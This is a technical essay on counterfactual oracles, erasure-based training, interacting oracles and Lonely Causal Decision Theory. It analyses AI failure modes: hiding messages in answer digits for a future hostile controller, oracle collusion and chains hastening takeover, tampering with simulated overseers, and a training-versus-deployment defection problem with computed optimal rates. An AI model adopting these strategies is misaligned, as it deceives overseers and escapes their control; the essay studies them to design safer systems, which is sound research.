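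In the bank example, the oracle's forecast can harm depositors even though the oracle has no incentive to cause a run. Suppose the chance of a run is 0.7 when nobody reads a forecast. The oracle reports 0.7, readers panic, and the chance rises further.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects to the counterfactual question. Anyone who reads an oracle's answer knows that the premise "nobody reads this answer" is false. If the outcome depends on what the reader comes to believe, the answer describes a situation the reader is not in. Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a range, chosen so that whichever part of it readers adopt and act on, the resulting chance still lies inside it. Suppose that higher reports smoothly raise the chance, and that reactions to a range never fall outside the reactions to the single values in it. Heitzig proves that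 the smallest such interval then runs from the chance when the oracle gives no information to the fixed point reached from there by asking repeatedly. For the charity, it runs from 0.5, the counterfactual oracle's answer, to 0.6, the stop-gradient oracle's answer.

Bengio and colleagues' predictor also forecasts what happens after an answer is published. A separate program then picks an answer that stays accurate, following written criteria that people can audit. If no answer stays accurate, the program can pick the one that comes closest. In the epidemic example, that answer is about 0.5, which helps policymakers less than the counterfactual oracle's false alarm.

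So the objection is strongest when someone needs to know what will actually happen, and weaker for warnings and for questions where the reader's reaction makes little difference to the outcome.

### What the proof takes for granted

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) represents the design as a twin network, a causal diagram with two copies of the world. The copies share the question, the answer and the background causes. In one copy people read the answer and respond to it, and in the other they don't. The reward depends only on the second copy. No path leads from the answer through its readers to the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the real world. The diagram is accurate only if the operators ensure that the causal links it omits are also absent in practice.

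One of the arrows missing from the causal diagram is the one from the answer to the outcome in the unread world. Armstrong states this requirement formally for a version of the oracle that predicts the next observation in a sequence. Given the history and an erasure, the probabilities of the next observation must be the same whatever the oracle predicts. The requirement fails if erased answers leak. If one erased forecast in ten reaches the donors anyway, the oracle's best report moves from 0.5 to about 0.506. It is 0.55 if half of them leak and 0.95 if nine in ten leak.

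Small leaks therefore do little damage when the oracle's influence is this mild. They matter more if some answer could give the oracle control of its own reward. Squared error hardly penalizes small deviations (a report that is off by 0.001 adds one millionth to the loss), so an oracle that gives many numbers could encode a message in their last digits with almost no penalty, and even a rare leak might make that worthwhile.

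The scoring also has to be secure. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle can't manipulate the automatic scoring system. If it can, the highest-scoring answer is whichever one manipulates the system best, and the proof doesn't show what that answer would be. Someone else might also take over the scoring. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) describes an oracle that foresees a hostile government or AI gaining control of its reward, and gives answers that help this future controller and harm the user.

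Even an honest scoring system can only score answers against what happens. If a doctor asks whether a treatment will work, the oracle's answer is informative only if someone tries the treatment when the answer is erased unread. Otherwise the oracle has no result to predict. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that the quality of the answers people read depends on how well the system scores the answers they don't read.

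The third requirement is that the oracle optimize only the reward in the current episode. A reader of *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's announcement of the design, suggested that an oracle that plans ahead could answer every question with the same manipulative message. Eventually the user would read it and release the oracle, which would then collect the maximum reward. Armstrong replied that the episode ends before the user reads anything, so an oracle with an episodic reward would gain nothing from this strategy. The reader asked whether that just assumes the AI will behave well. Armstrong answered that the designers choose the reward, and can define it and train on it one episode at a time. This leaves open whether training would produce a model that optimizes nothing else.

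An episodic reward may still not be enough for an oracle that treats its own choice as evidence about earlier choices, like the agent in Xu and Hubinger's button example. Another reader of the announcement pointed out that if such an oracle gives the manipulative answer, earlier oracles probably did too, and one of them may already be free and about to release the current oracle before it shuts down.

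Erasure must also actually be random. If the charity hid its forecasts only in weeks when its website was down, E(*F* | *E*) would be the success rate of appeals made while the website was down. An oracle that could influence the random device would also have a reason to avoid erasure, because it scores zero without erasure and minus its squared error, which is never above zero, with erasure.

These conditions are for one oracle and one question. Asking again after an erasure, or asking a second oracle, can bring the influence back.

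### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the design with a small experiment. An oracle predicts the profits of 26 fictional companies, numbered from 1 to 26. If erasure happens, company *i* makes a profit of 26 − *i*. If people read the prediction, investors and customers react, and the company's profit becomes 0.7 times its profit under erasure plus 0.6 times the prediction. If the oracle predicts 6 for a company that would make 6 under erasure, the company makes 7.8.

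The oracle is a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. Its input identifies a company, its output is that company's predicted profit, and it learns only from erased episodes. Armstrong and O'Rourke found that as training went on, its squared error went to zero on erased predictions but not on published ones.

Once the network has learned the erased profits, it predicts *b* for a company whose erased profit is *b*. Publishing this prediction changes the profit to 0.7*b* + 0.6*b* = 1.3*b*, so the prediction is too low by 0.3*b*, or 7.5 for the first company. The average of *b*² over the values from 0 to 25 is 212.5, so if each company comes up equally often, the second error settles at a mean square of 0.09 × 212.5, or about 19.1. More training can't lower this figure, because the network already predicts its target perfectly.

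An accurate published prediction must satisfy *p* = 0.7*b* + 0.6*p*, so *p* = 1.75*b*. For the first company, an accurate oracle would announce a profit of 43.75, and the company would make that much. The counterfactual oracle announces 25, and the company makes 32.5. As with the charity, the accurate oracle moves the outcome further from what it would have been without a published prediction.

The experiment shows that the procedure learns the intended target in a simple case, but it doesn't test whether a capable oracle would avoid manipulating outcomes to improve its score. The network never receives the outcome of a published prediction, so it has no data from which to learn that its predictions affect profits. The profits also have no randomness, so an oracle couldn't gain anything by making them more predictable, and the false certainty of the charity example can't arise. An oracle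 that maximized its score on published predictions would therefore report 1.75*b*, the accurate answer.

### Randomly chosen training episodes

Dai restates the design as ordinary supervised learning, where a model learns to match labels. Armstrong's "erasure" becomes the selection of the current episode for training, and episodes are chosen at random. People may look at the question to produce the label, but the output stays locked away until a simple automatic calculation measures its distance from the label, so the output can't influence the label. Training continues for as long as the oracle is in use, so that it can adapt when the world changes.

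Paul Christiano had proposed the same arrangement for supervising machines that make decisions too quickly or too often for a person to check. In *Human in counterfactual loop*, he describes a system that might trade assets or operate heavy machinery. Whenever it needs guidance, it flips a biased coin that has, say, a 0.001% chance of landing heads. On heads, the system consults a human overseer, who can take hours to reply. Whichever way the coin lands, the system predicts what the overseer would say if consulted and acts on the prediction. With ten million decisions a day, about a hundred would go to the overseer.

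The overseer's verdict replaces the charity's result, and heads replaces erasure. Since the predictor can't foresee the coin, it only has to answer an ordinary conditional question about what the overseer will say if the coin comes up heads. Christiano expects any useful predictor to be able to answer such questions. He argues that with a strong predictor, any failure is either a wrong prediction of the overseer or a mistake the overseer would have made too.

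He keeps the probability of heads above zero because overseers who never see a case lose their skill, and weaker predictors need data from real consultations. A very good predictor might not need those consultations and could instead predict what a particular person would say if they had been trained for the job.

The method's main advantage over training on old data comes from making the random draw after the model answers. Suppose a model learns from last year's charity appeals and then forecasts this year's. It can tell the two sets apart, by the date if nothing else, so good forecasts on the first don't guarantee good forecasts on the second. Suppose instead that the model answers first and a coin flip then determines whether the case is for training or for use. Because the flip doesn't depend on anything the model saw, both kinds of case have the same distribution of inputs, and no feature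 of a case can help the model guess which kind it is facing. If it gives bad answers in one training case out of a thousand, it gives them at the same rate in use. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano calls this a formal guarantee, provided the learner can't predict the draw. He thinks less demanding methods will usually be enough, and he would be surprised if researchers ever needed cryptographically secure random numbers to make the draw.

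This guarantee is about rates, so it offers little protection if a single bad answer could be catastrophic. If one case in a hundred goes to training, the first bad answer has a 99% chance of being one that people use. The guarantee also covers only what happens until the oracle answers. The charity's oracle, for example, reports 0.5 in both kinds of case, but the report is accurate in only one.

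Random draws are harder to arrange for a model that has already finished training. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers describing to such a model a world where people have committed to ignoring its output if a random number comes up a certain way, then asking what happens there. This works only if the model believes the number is truly random, which no description can guarantee. The final version of the proposal is to ask the model to predict a world with no powerful AI systems.

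### A counterfactual objective or a false belief

An oracle could report 0.5 for the charity in two cases. It might predict that donors will probably read its report and that this will raise the chance to 0.55, but still report 0.5 because its objective concerns only what happens if nobody reads it. Or its objective might be to predict what will actually happen, but it wrongly expects that nobody will read the report. Rubi and Johannes call the first case a counterfactual objective and attribute the second to the oracle's model of the world.

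Random erasure trains the oracle's objective without requiring it to hold false beliefs, and an oracle with accurate beliefs can be useful in other ways. Armstrong suggests asking the sequence-predicting version for two forecasts, one that assumes erasure and one that doesn't. The difference between them indicates how much scope there is for manipulation. In the charity example, the forecasts are 0.5 and 0.6. An oracle that believed no one would read its output would give 0.5 both times.

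The false belief would also be hard to install and maintain. Rubi and Johannes expect that developers would need either interpretability tools good enough to find and remove the oracle's knowledge of itself, or training data censored so heavily that the oracle couldn't infer its own existence. Even a fact as simple as "machines can make predictions" might be enough for it to do so. Removing that much information could make the oracle worse at predicting other things. And if the charity's oracle sees a news report about one of its own forecasts, it will have evidence against the belief.

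Rubi and Johannes nevertheless think the false belief would be safer. An oracle that believes it can't affect the world has no reason to try, whereas an oracle with a counterfactual objective knows it can, and only its objective keeps it from using that knowledge. They compare the second oracle to a person asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman in a fight. The question is about a fictional world, but the person may choose an answer that impresses their friends in the real one.

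*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* keeps the objective but erases answers only in the world model that the oracle uses for planning, so users can read every answer. Without real erasures, though, nobody observes what happens when an answer is erased, so there is nothing to check the answers against. Rubi and Johannes warn that when nobody can verify what would have happened in the counterfactual world, training may favor a version of that world that is easier to predict but less accurate.

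## How influence returns through repeated questions and other oracles

Erasure removes an oracle's reason to steer its readers only if nothing replaces the erased answer. But people who lose an answer usually still want one, and the obvious next step is to ask a second oracle, which Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against.

Let *E*₁ and *E*₂ be the events that the first and second oracles' answers are erased. The charity wants to know E(*F* | *E*₁, *E*₂), the expected result if nobody reads either answer. But the first oracle is scored whenever *E*₁ happens, so its best answer is E(*F* | *E*₁). In most of those cases, donors have read the second oracle's forecast.

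Suppose each erasure has a 1% chance and there is no third oracle. The second oracle reports 0.5 because it is scored only when nobody has read a report. The first oracle calculates that donors have a 99% chance of reading that 0.5, and that reading it raises the chance of success to 0.55. Its best report is therefore 0.99 × 0.55 + 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.5495. With a third oracle, the first would report about 0.574, and each additional oracle would bring its report closer to the fixed point of 0.6.

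That does the charity no harm, since the published forecast becomes more accurate. The effect can be harmful in the epidemic example, where a lone counterfactual oracle's warning leads policymakers to prevent the outbreak. If policymakers have a second oracle to fall back on, the first predicts that they will read the second's warning and stop the outbreak if its own report is erased, so it reports a 1% chance of many cases. Policymakers read that report and do nothing, and the outbreak happens. Adding a third oracle would turn the first one's report back into a warning, so the public gets a useful alarm when the number of oracles is odd and a false reassurance when it is even.

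The charity could go without a forecast one week in a hundred. It could also score the first oracle only when every reserve answer is lost too. With three oracles, that happens once in a million episodes, so the first oracle would hardly ever learn. Its answers would also describe a world where people had just lost three forecasts in a row and might be behaving strangely.

### Linked questions

A ban on repeating a question is hard to enforce because the same question can be asked in many ways. Rubi and Johannes expect operators to rephrase important questions or break them into parts, and the answers to the new questions can reveal the hidden answer.

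Suppose the charity asks one oracle for the chance that the appeal reaches its target and, separately, for the chance that it falls short. Each answer is erased independently, with a probability of 1 in 100. If the first answer is erased, donors can still work it out 99 times out of 100 by subtracting the second from 1.

If the oracle treats its other answer as fixed, it ends up at about 0.598, just short of the fixed point. But it might recognize that the same reasoning produces both answers, so they will agree. A higher report on one question then goes with a higher report on the other, and the chance of success when the oracle is scored is 0.302 + 0.495*p*. Expected loss is then lowest at *p* = 1.0, which is the false certainty the design was supposed to prevent.

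Armstrong and O'Rourke's design allows a partial fix. A single erasure can cover a whole batch of questions, with the reward

*R* = *I*_E[*S*(*F*₁, *o*₁) + … + *S*(*F*ₘ, *o*ₘ)],

so people read either all of the answers or none. This works for questions that the charity knows are linked and asks together. It doesn't help when someone asks next Tuesday how much money the charity will have in the bank on Friday.

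### Two organizations with separate oracles

Influence can also return through other oracles, even when nobody repeats a question. Rubi and Johannes imagine that two AI companies, OpenAI and DeepMind, each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts a world in which nobody reads its answer, but people there still read the other company's forecast.

For the charity, let organizations A and B each publish a report, and let donors respond to the average of whatever reports they can read. When A's report vanishes, they read B's, and the reverse. Leaving aside the rare cases where both vanish, the best reports satisfy

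*p*_A = 0.3 + 0.5*p*_B and *p*_B = 0.3 + 0.5*p*_A.

Substituting one equation into the other gives *p*_A = 0.45 + 0.25*p*_A, so both oracles report 0.6, the fixed point they were built to avoid. If they start at 0.5 and take turns adjusting, their reports go through 0.55, 0.575 and so on, the same sequence a stop-gradient oracle produces by repeated best response.

In the bank example, a pair of oracles leads to a worse outcome than a lone counterfactual oracle, which reports a 0.7 chance of a run. If the pair starts at 0.7, its forecasts rise to 0.9, at which point both are accurate and the bank will probably fail.

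Rubi and Johannes hold that only fixed points can be equilibria for such a pair. This is true if higher reports never lower the chance of the event, but it fails in the epidemic case. Suppose A's oracle forecasts an outbreak and B's forecasts none. If policymakers see only B's forecast, they do nothing and the outbreak comes, as A's oracle predicted. If they see only A's, they prevent the outbreak, as B's oracle predicted. Each oracle is right about the world in which its own report is unseen, so neither has a reason to change its report, and policymakers receive contradictory forecasts.

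Erasing one oracle's forecast has less effect when there are more oracles. If donors respond to the average of ten similar forecasts, hiding one changes almost nothing, so the oracle that made it is predicting a world very close to the real one. The problem extends beyond erasure. Bengio and colleagues state their safety guarantee for a single predictor and leave interacting predictors to future work.

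The oracles don't even have to know about each other. As a reader of Dai's essay pointed out, erasing one oracle's output leaves the others' outputs in circulation, so each oracle learns from outcomes that the others have shaped. The reader's remark also suggests a remedy, which is for everyone to use the same random draw. The more often B's answer vanishes along with A's, the closer both oracles come to the intended answer:

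| Share of A's erasures in which B's answer also vanishes | Both oracles report |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent draws) | 0.598 |
| 50% | 0.533 |
| 90% | 0.505 |
| 100% | 0.500 |

So imperfect coordination still helps a good deal. But the organizations would have to tell one another which topics they were asking about, and rivals might refuse. Everyone would also lose their forecasts at the same time. Even one outsider who keeps publishing would put a forecast back into the world the others are predicting.

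### Which world should the oracle describe?

Instead of using erasure to specify a world without the oracle's influence, designers could ask the oracle what would happen if it didn't exist. Rubi and Johannes argue that it would predict that people build a replacement, because being asked an important question is strong evidence that people want an oracle's answer. The replacement would also predict a world without itself, in which people build another, and so on. The answers pass back up this chain until they reach a fixed point, which the original oracle reports.

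This regress can occur only if people have time to get another oracle. While oracles are scarce, a question about Friday's appeal seems safe because nobody can build one between Monday and Friday, but once they are common, the charity can rent one in minutes. The same difficulty arises in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, whose oracle predicts a world where its users see a blank screen. The paper warns that the oracle's answers become harder to interpret if people in that world routinely turn to a second oracle. Heitzig would have the oracle report a range for the charity, 0.5 to 0.6, which at least contains every answer along the chain.

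Records from before this oracle was deployed provide training data for a world without it, although a model can fit them without learning to ignore its own influence. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* suggests also using past occasions when the oracle answered a different question and its answer gave no information about the current one. When questions are linked, it can be hard to identify those occasions.

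Asking oracles to predict a world where no oracle can exist would stop the regress, and Rubi and Johannes think a change this drastic is necessary to avoid fixed points among interacting oracles. They also say that nobody knows how to train for it, because a random draw can't produce such a world to check the answers against. Such a world would also be very different from ours. It might still produce useful alignment research, but not good policies for delaying the deployment of advanced AI. It is unclear what else to exclude, since human forecasters and trading programs can set off self-fulfilling prophecies too, and a world without any predictors would have very little of the modern economy.

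A milder version keeps the oracles but supposes that nobody can ever read their answers. People would then have no reason to build a replacement, since they couldn't read its answers either. But the oracle would have to treat this restriction as something like a law of nature, and an ordinary erasure doesn't produce such a world. The closest available data would come from erasing every oracle's answer at once, and even then people would expect to receive forecasts again the next day.

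In Rubi and Johannes's last option, people read a forecast from a simpler predictor that gives fixed probabilities, and the oracle predicts what happens when they do. If the simpler predictor's answer is 0.5, the oracle reports 0.55 for the charity. This looks like the easiest alternative to train. In randomly chosen episodes, the charity would publish the simpler predictor's number, keep the oracle's hidden, and score the oracle's against the result. People would have less reason to look for another forecast, provided they couldn't tell which kind they had, so the charity would have to mislead its donors one week in a hundred.

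The choice of stand-in also matters because it determines the oracle's answer. In the epidemic example, the oracle forecasts an outbreak if the stand-in always reports 0.1 and no outbreak if it always reports 0.9. Rubi and Johannes note that it would be dangerous to let the oracle choose the stand-in.

| Counterfactual world | Report for the charity | How to train for it | Distance from our world |
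|---|---|---|---|
| This oracle doesn't exist | 0.5, rising toward 0.6 if people replace it | Old records, or occasions with unrelated questions | Small |
| No oracle can exist | About 0.5 | Nobody knows | Large |
| Nobody can read any oracle | About 0.5 | Erasing every oracle at once comes closest | Moderate |
| A simple predictor reports 0.5 instead | 0.55 | Publish its answer in random episodes | Small |

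*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) uses conditional predictions instead of choosing a counterfactual world. For example, predictors give the chance of success if the charity publishes nothing and the chance if it publishes 0.6. They compete in a zero-sum game, so they can't all profit from making the world more predictable. The paper establishes that this rewards honesty when all the predictors have the same information, but its training experiments use only a toy environment.

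### An adversary who controls the score

The donors and policymakers in these examples don't care how well the oracle scores, but someone else might. Even when erasure hides an answer from its readers, the answer can't be scored until the outcome is known, so a three-month forecast leaves three months in which somebody could seize the scoring system. Dai calls this reward takeover, and it is one of his reasons for disputing Armstrong and O'Rourke's claim that their designs are both safe and useful.

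Suppose the charity's oracle assigns a 1% chance to a hostile AI controlling its score by Friday. The AI would open the locked record and give a perfect score to any answer containing a message that helps it take power sooner. An honest report of 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.25. Hiding part of a message in the third decimal place adds about a millionth to that loss, but the chance of a perfect score reduces it by 0.01 × 0.25, or 0.0025. The oracle would lower its expected loss by hiding the message whenever the chance of a takeover is above about four in a million.

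The arrangement requires the hostile AI to reward the oracle in a world where nobody read the message, even though the message helps the AI only in worlds where somebody did. An AI that cares only about its own world would withhold the reward. Decision theorists disagree about whether an ideally rational agent would give it in such cases. The oracle needs no unusual decision theory, because it only has to predict which answer will score best.

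A message from the future can also reach the user without any bribe. Suppose someone asks an oracle to predict the text of a research report due in a month, and there is a 1% chance that a hostile AI will write it instead of people. An oracle that samples from its predictions will return the AI's text one time in a hundred. Narrower questions limit the damage. If the user asks only whether a line of research has more than a 20% chance of succeeding, the hostile scenario can shift that probability by at most about one percentage point, so it changes the answer only when the probability was already very close to 20%.

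Short prediction ranges make a takeover harder to exploit. If the oracle forecasts only ten minutes ahead, the adversary has ten minutes to seize control and reward the oracle. But a series of oracles can extend influence over a longer period. Suppose a hostile AI would emerge on day ten and each oracle forecasts two days ahead. An oracle consulted on day nine has a reason to help bring the takeover forward to that day. That puts the takeover within range of an oracle consulted on day eight, and the chain can continue back to today.

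One way to break the chain is to stop using all oracles for *N* days whenever an *N*-day forecast is erased. Then no later oracle can pass on a message in the world where the first one earns its score. Erasures are rare, so insurance could compensate customers for the interruption. Another way is to agree on certain dates that no forecast may cross. Both approaches need worldwide cooperation and make today's safety depend on whether people will follow the rule later, when longer forecasts might be very tempting.

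This kind of chain needs a hostile AI that would arise even if every oracle answered honestly, so it can hasten a takeover but not cause one. Two oracles, A and B, running at the same time can remove that limit if each includes in its answer the design of an AI that will reward the other. When A's answer vanishes and B's doesn't, people read B's answer and may build the AI it describes, which then rewards A.

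B gains nothing from its own message in that case, so two oracles that follow causal decision theory wouldn't make the trade. But it isn't enough for A alone to reason causally. B might already be committed to a design that rewards A only if A's answer contains the matching message. With independent 1% erasures, people read B's message in 99 of every 100 episodes that count toward A's score, so A does best by including the matching message. Shared erasures remove this incentive, because A then never earns a score while people are reading B's answer.

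Restricting what an oracle can say also helps. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, must choose from a short list of answers people consider safe. Rounding the charity's forecast to two decimal places leaves 101 possible reports, or less than seven bits of information. But safe answers can combine into a dangerous one. If a user gets the first five bits of an answer from one oracle and the next five from another, each can supply half of a harmful message. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore advise settling the first oracle's reward before consulting the second, which is possible only if someone can check half an answer on its own.

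Bengio and colleagues train their predictor on a fixed dataset, so future scores can't affect the current training run and an adversary who appears after deployment can't reward the predictor. Later events can still enter the dataset for a future run, and the approach assumes that nobody has selected those data maliciously. It also gives up the continuous learning that lets Dai's version adapt when the world changes.

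Protecting the recorded score is not enough if the adversary can change the outcome itself. In the discussion under his essay, Dai distinguished an oracle whose goal is a low recorded loss from one whose goal is an answer that matches the truth. Only the first can gain from tampering with the record, but both can gain if somebody makes the answer come true. He concluded that training would have to produce an oracle that tries to match the truth while acting as if it had no causal influence over the truth, and he thought such an agent rather unnatural.

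## Lonely causal decision theory

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (Shimi and Hubinger, 2021) describes an agent that partly matches the oracle Dai had in mind. An LCDT agent reasons about the physical world as a CDT agent does, but when it chooses, it assumes its choice can't affect other agents' decisions or its own later ones. Because this restriction is part of the decision rule, it requires no erasures or changes to the scoring.

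### Ruling out more than deception

Shimi and Hubinger wanted to rule out deception, especially by a model that behaves well in training because it expects to gain by misbehaving later. They think defining deception and forbidding it won't work, because a definition that covered every trick would have to spell out what people really want, which is nearly the whole alignment problem. Deception can also be harder to detect than to carry out. For example, an AI that paints can probably find an obscure picture to copy more easily than anyone else can show that the picture is a copy.

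The aim is therefore to find a broader property that is easier to state and that excludes deception along with some harmless behavior. Deception is a way of influencing people's decisions, so an agent that sees no point in influencing decisions sees no point in deceiving anyone. Such an agent also sees no point in harmless influence, such as asking someone to open a door.

Lonely causal decision theory doesn't give the agent good goals. A commenter on the post pointed out that a lonely agent might delete itself to free up disk space, since it would expect its future self to act the same either way. Hubinger agreed but replied that the agent would do this in training too, where developers could see and correct it. His standard is that the agent misbehaves in deployment if and only if it misbehaves in training.

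### From a diagram to a decision

The procedure starts from a causal diagram of the agent's situation. Every node that represents an agent's choice is labeled as a decision node. Other nodes, called utility nodes, represent what the agent values, which may differ from the reward it received in training.

1. Find every path of arrows from the agent's present decision to another decision, whether a person's, another AI's or the agent's own at a later time.
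2. On each path, cut the last arrow, the one that enters the other decision.
3. Give that other decision a probability distribution that doesn't depend on what the agent does now. To find it, take a fixed prior over the agent's own choice, work out how the other party would respond to each possible choice, and average the responses.
4. Pick the action with the highest expected utility in the altered diagram, as CDT would.

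If the other party makes decision *d* with probability *P*(*d* | *a*) after the agent's action *a*, and the prior gives that action probability π(*a*), step 3 uses

*P*′(*d*) = Σₐ π(*a*)*P*(*d* | *a*).

Cutting a path where it first reaches another decision stops the agent's influence from travelling further along it, so the arrows between other agents can stay. A lonely agent therefore still knows that one donor may follow another's lead. The cuts apply only while the agent is choosing. At other times, it can keep and improve an accurate model of the world, including how people react to its actions.

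Shimi and Hubinger leave open how to compute the prior. Koen Holtman, who wrote *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, noted in the discussion that it is also unclear whether the prior may take earlier events into account, and he suggested letting designers tune this. Shimi and Hubinger treat the question as minor because the prior doesn't affect the agent's choice in any of their test problems. The prior can matter only if the agent can affect some quantity by a route that passes through no other agent, and an agent further downstream also affects that quantity.

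### The charity appeal

The charity appeal meets both conditions. The predictor's score depends directly on its report, and it also depends on the donors, who read the report. Since donors are agents, LCDT cuts the arrow from the report to their decisions and has them respond to the reports that the prior leads them to expect. If the prior's mean report is *m*, the chance of success becomes

*q* = 0.3 + 0.5*m*,

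and the actual report *p* no longer appears in it. With *q* fixed, squared error rewards honesty again, so the predictor reports 0.3 + 0.5*m*.

| Mean of the prior | Report | True chance once published | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.575 | 0.025 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

No prior leads to the false certainty of 1.0. A uniform prior over all possible reports has a mean of 0.5 and gives an answer of 0.55. Rubi and Johannes's oracle gave the same answer when people read a simple predictor's forecast of 0.5 instead of the oracle's, and the prior plays the same role here as that forecast.

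Only a prior with a mean of 0.6 matches the report it leads to. If the designers replace the prior with the predictor's latest report after each appeal, they are running repeated best response, and the predictor ends up reporting 0.6, as the stop-gradient oracle does.

The predictor then has the same trouble with self-fulfilling prophecies. In the bank example, priors concentrated at 0.1 and at 0.9 each lead to a matching report, so whoever picks the prior may be deciding whether the bank survives. In the epidemic example, policymakers react only to forecasts above one half, so the prior's mean alone doesn't determine the report. If the prior assigns probability *r* to such a forecast, the predictor expects social distancing with probability *r* and reports a 1 − *r* chance of many cases. If *r* is one half, it reports 0.5, so policymakers do nothing and the outbreak happens.

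The labels matter at least as much as the prior. Shimi and Hubinger say that their guarantees disappear if the agent doesn't know which nodes are decisions. For instance, it might model a person as many small mechanisms, none of which is an agent. Suppose that half of the response to the charity's forecast comes from an unlabelled automatic matching fund. With *m* at 0.6, the predictor now takes its influence through the fund into account, and it reports 0.65 when the true chance is 0.625. If the donors are unlabelled too, no causal links are cut and it reports 1.0.

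### Imitation and self-modification

Decision theorists usually compare theories on puzzles such as Newcomb's problem, in which an agent faces someone who has already predicted its choice. Shimi and Hubinger did the same at first, but found that such puzzles didn't show how much capability an agent gives up to avoid deception. They instead wrote small problems modelled on training and worked out by hand what CDT and LCDT would do in each.

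The simplest example is imitation. A human picks *a* with probability 1/4 and *b* with probability 3/4, and the agent gets 1 if it picks the same action and 0 otherwise. The agent's choice has no causal effect on the human's, so LCDT has no links to cut. CDT and LCDT therefore both recommend *b*, with an expected payoff of 0.75.

Repeating the task can reward an agent for deliberately failing the early rounds. In the first *n* − 1 rounds, the agent knows what the human will do and gets 1 for each match, while a match in the last round is worth 2*n*. If the agent has been wrong in every earlier round, the human copies its last action. Otherwise the human picks at random. With ten rounds, an agent that always tries to match the human gets 9 from the first nine rounds and an average of 10 from the last, for an average total of 19, while an agent that deliberately fails the first nine gets 20.

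CDT fails nine times, giving up accuracy now to make a human easier to predict later. Hubinger feared the same behavior from a model that returns bland subanswers to its overseer. LCDT removes the causal arrows from each round to the human's final choice and to the agent's own later choices. In every early round, an LCDT agent therefore calculates that matching earns a point and failing gains nothing, so it matches and finishes with 19 points.

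In other versions of the problems, the agent can first rewrite the program that it will later run. A CDT agent gains nothing from this in plain imitation, because its existing program already picks *b*. But it can gain when it is imitating a simulated HCH, the idealized tree of people consulting one another, and can rewrite the simulated people as well. If they originally choose *b* three times in four, making them always choose *b* raises the expected score from 0.75 to 1, so a CDT agent tampers with them.

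LCDT cuts every arrow out of the rewriting step because each one leads into a decision, either the agent's own or a simulated person's. The agent therefore expects 0.75 whatever it does. Shimi and Hubinger assume that an indifferent agent will do whatever takes the least effort and leave everything alone. They don't make this assumption when a human reads the agent's answer and approves or disapproves of it. In that case, an indifferent agent has no reason to give a good answer.

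### The deception problem

The last test is whether an agent waits until deployment to misbehave. The agent goes through *N* training steps and then *M* deployment steps. At each step it can cooperate or defect, but it can't tell which step it is at or remember earlier ones. In training, an overseer sees the action. Defecting earns a reward of 1 and ends the run, while cooperating earns nothing and leads to the next step. In deployment nobody is watching, and defecting earns a reward of 4. An agent that cooperates at every step gets 0.

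With one step of each kind, an agent that defects with probability *x* at every step has an expected payoff of

*x* + 4*x*(1 − *x*) = 5*x* − 4*x*².

The best defection rate is 5/8, which gives an expected payoff of about 1.56, compared with 1 for always defecting. An agent that defects at this rate gets through training with probability 3/8, and if it does, it then defects with probability 5/8.

The post gives the rate as 1/3, citing most analyses of the problem, but that figure comes from a version with different payoffs. In the original version, described in *absent minded driver dilemma*, a driver passes two identical exits and can't remember whether he has already passed one. His payoff is 0 for leaving at the first exit, 4 for leaving at the second, and 1 for driving past both. If he leaves at each exit with probability *x*, his expected payoff is 4*x*(1 − *x*) + (1 − *x*)², which is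 highest at *x* = 1/3. Shimi and Hubinger moved the payoff of 1 from the end of the road to the first exit, which makes leaving early more attractive.

A result by Aumann, Hart and Perry suggests that a causal reasoner can stick to the best plan when it reaches a step. As restated in *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025), the result is that every strategy that is optimal at the planning stage is also optimal at the action stage. Piccione and Rubinstein, who introduced the driver, had thought that his plan and his later choice could conflict. Aumann, Hart and Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the two involve different considerations but are not inconsistent.

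The deception problem is small enough to check this directly. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) gives a formula for the probability of being at each step, known as generalized thirding. For an agent that defects at rate *x*, the probability is 1/(2 − *x*) for training and (1 − *x*)/(2 − *x*) for deployment. Defecting now instead of cooperating gains 1 − 4*x* if this is training, because it forfeits an expected 4*x* later, and gains 4 if this is deployment. The average gain is

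(5 − 8*x*)/(2 − *x*),

which is zero exactly when *x* is 5/8. At any lower rate the agent would want to defect more, and at any higher rate less.

Shimi and Hubinger's conclusion still holds after the correction, since a defection rate of 5/8 is short of certainty. They also suggest that the rate might approach 1 when deployment is much longer than training, but with their payoffs it approaches 0. If the model cooperates with probability *c* at each of *N* training steps and *M* deployment steps, its expected payoff is 1 − *c*^*N* + 4*c*^*N*(1 − *c*^*M*), which is highest when *c*^*M* = 3*N*/(4(*N* + *M*)).

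| Training steps | Deployment steps | Best defection rate per step | Chance of defecting in training | Chance of defecting in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

An agent that will have a hundred unmonitored opportunities to defect loses little by cooperating at almost every step, since it will very probably defect at one of them. The longer an AI is deployed relative to its training, the less its developers can learn from its good behavior in training. This makes the problem worse than the post's estimate suggests and strengthens the case for a remedy.

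LCDT always defects here. If the agent is in training, its payoff depends on the overseer, whose decision it thinks it can't affect, so both actions look equally good. If it is in deployment, defecting yields 4 and cooperating yields at most 4. The agent doesn't know which case it is in, so defecting looks better overall. It defects at the first training step, and the developers catch it.

A well-intentioned agent would cooperate throughout, and Shimi and Hubinger agree that this would be better. But this agent has an incentive to defect, and they want that incentive to be visible while somebody is watching. Shimi said LCDT doesn't try to solve the separate problem of what the developers should do after catching it.

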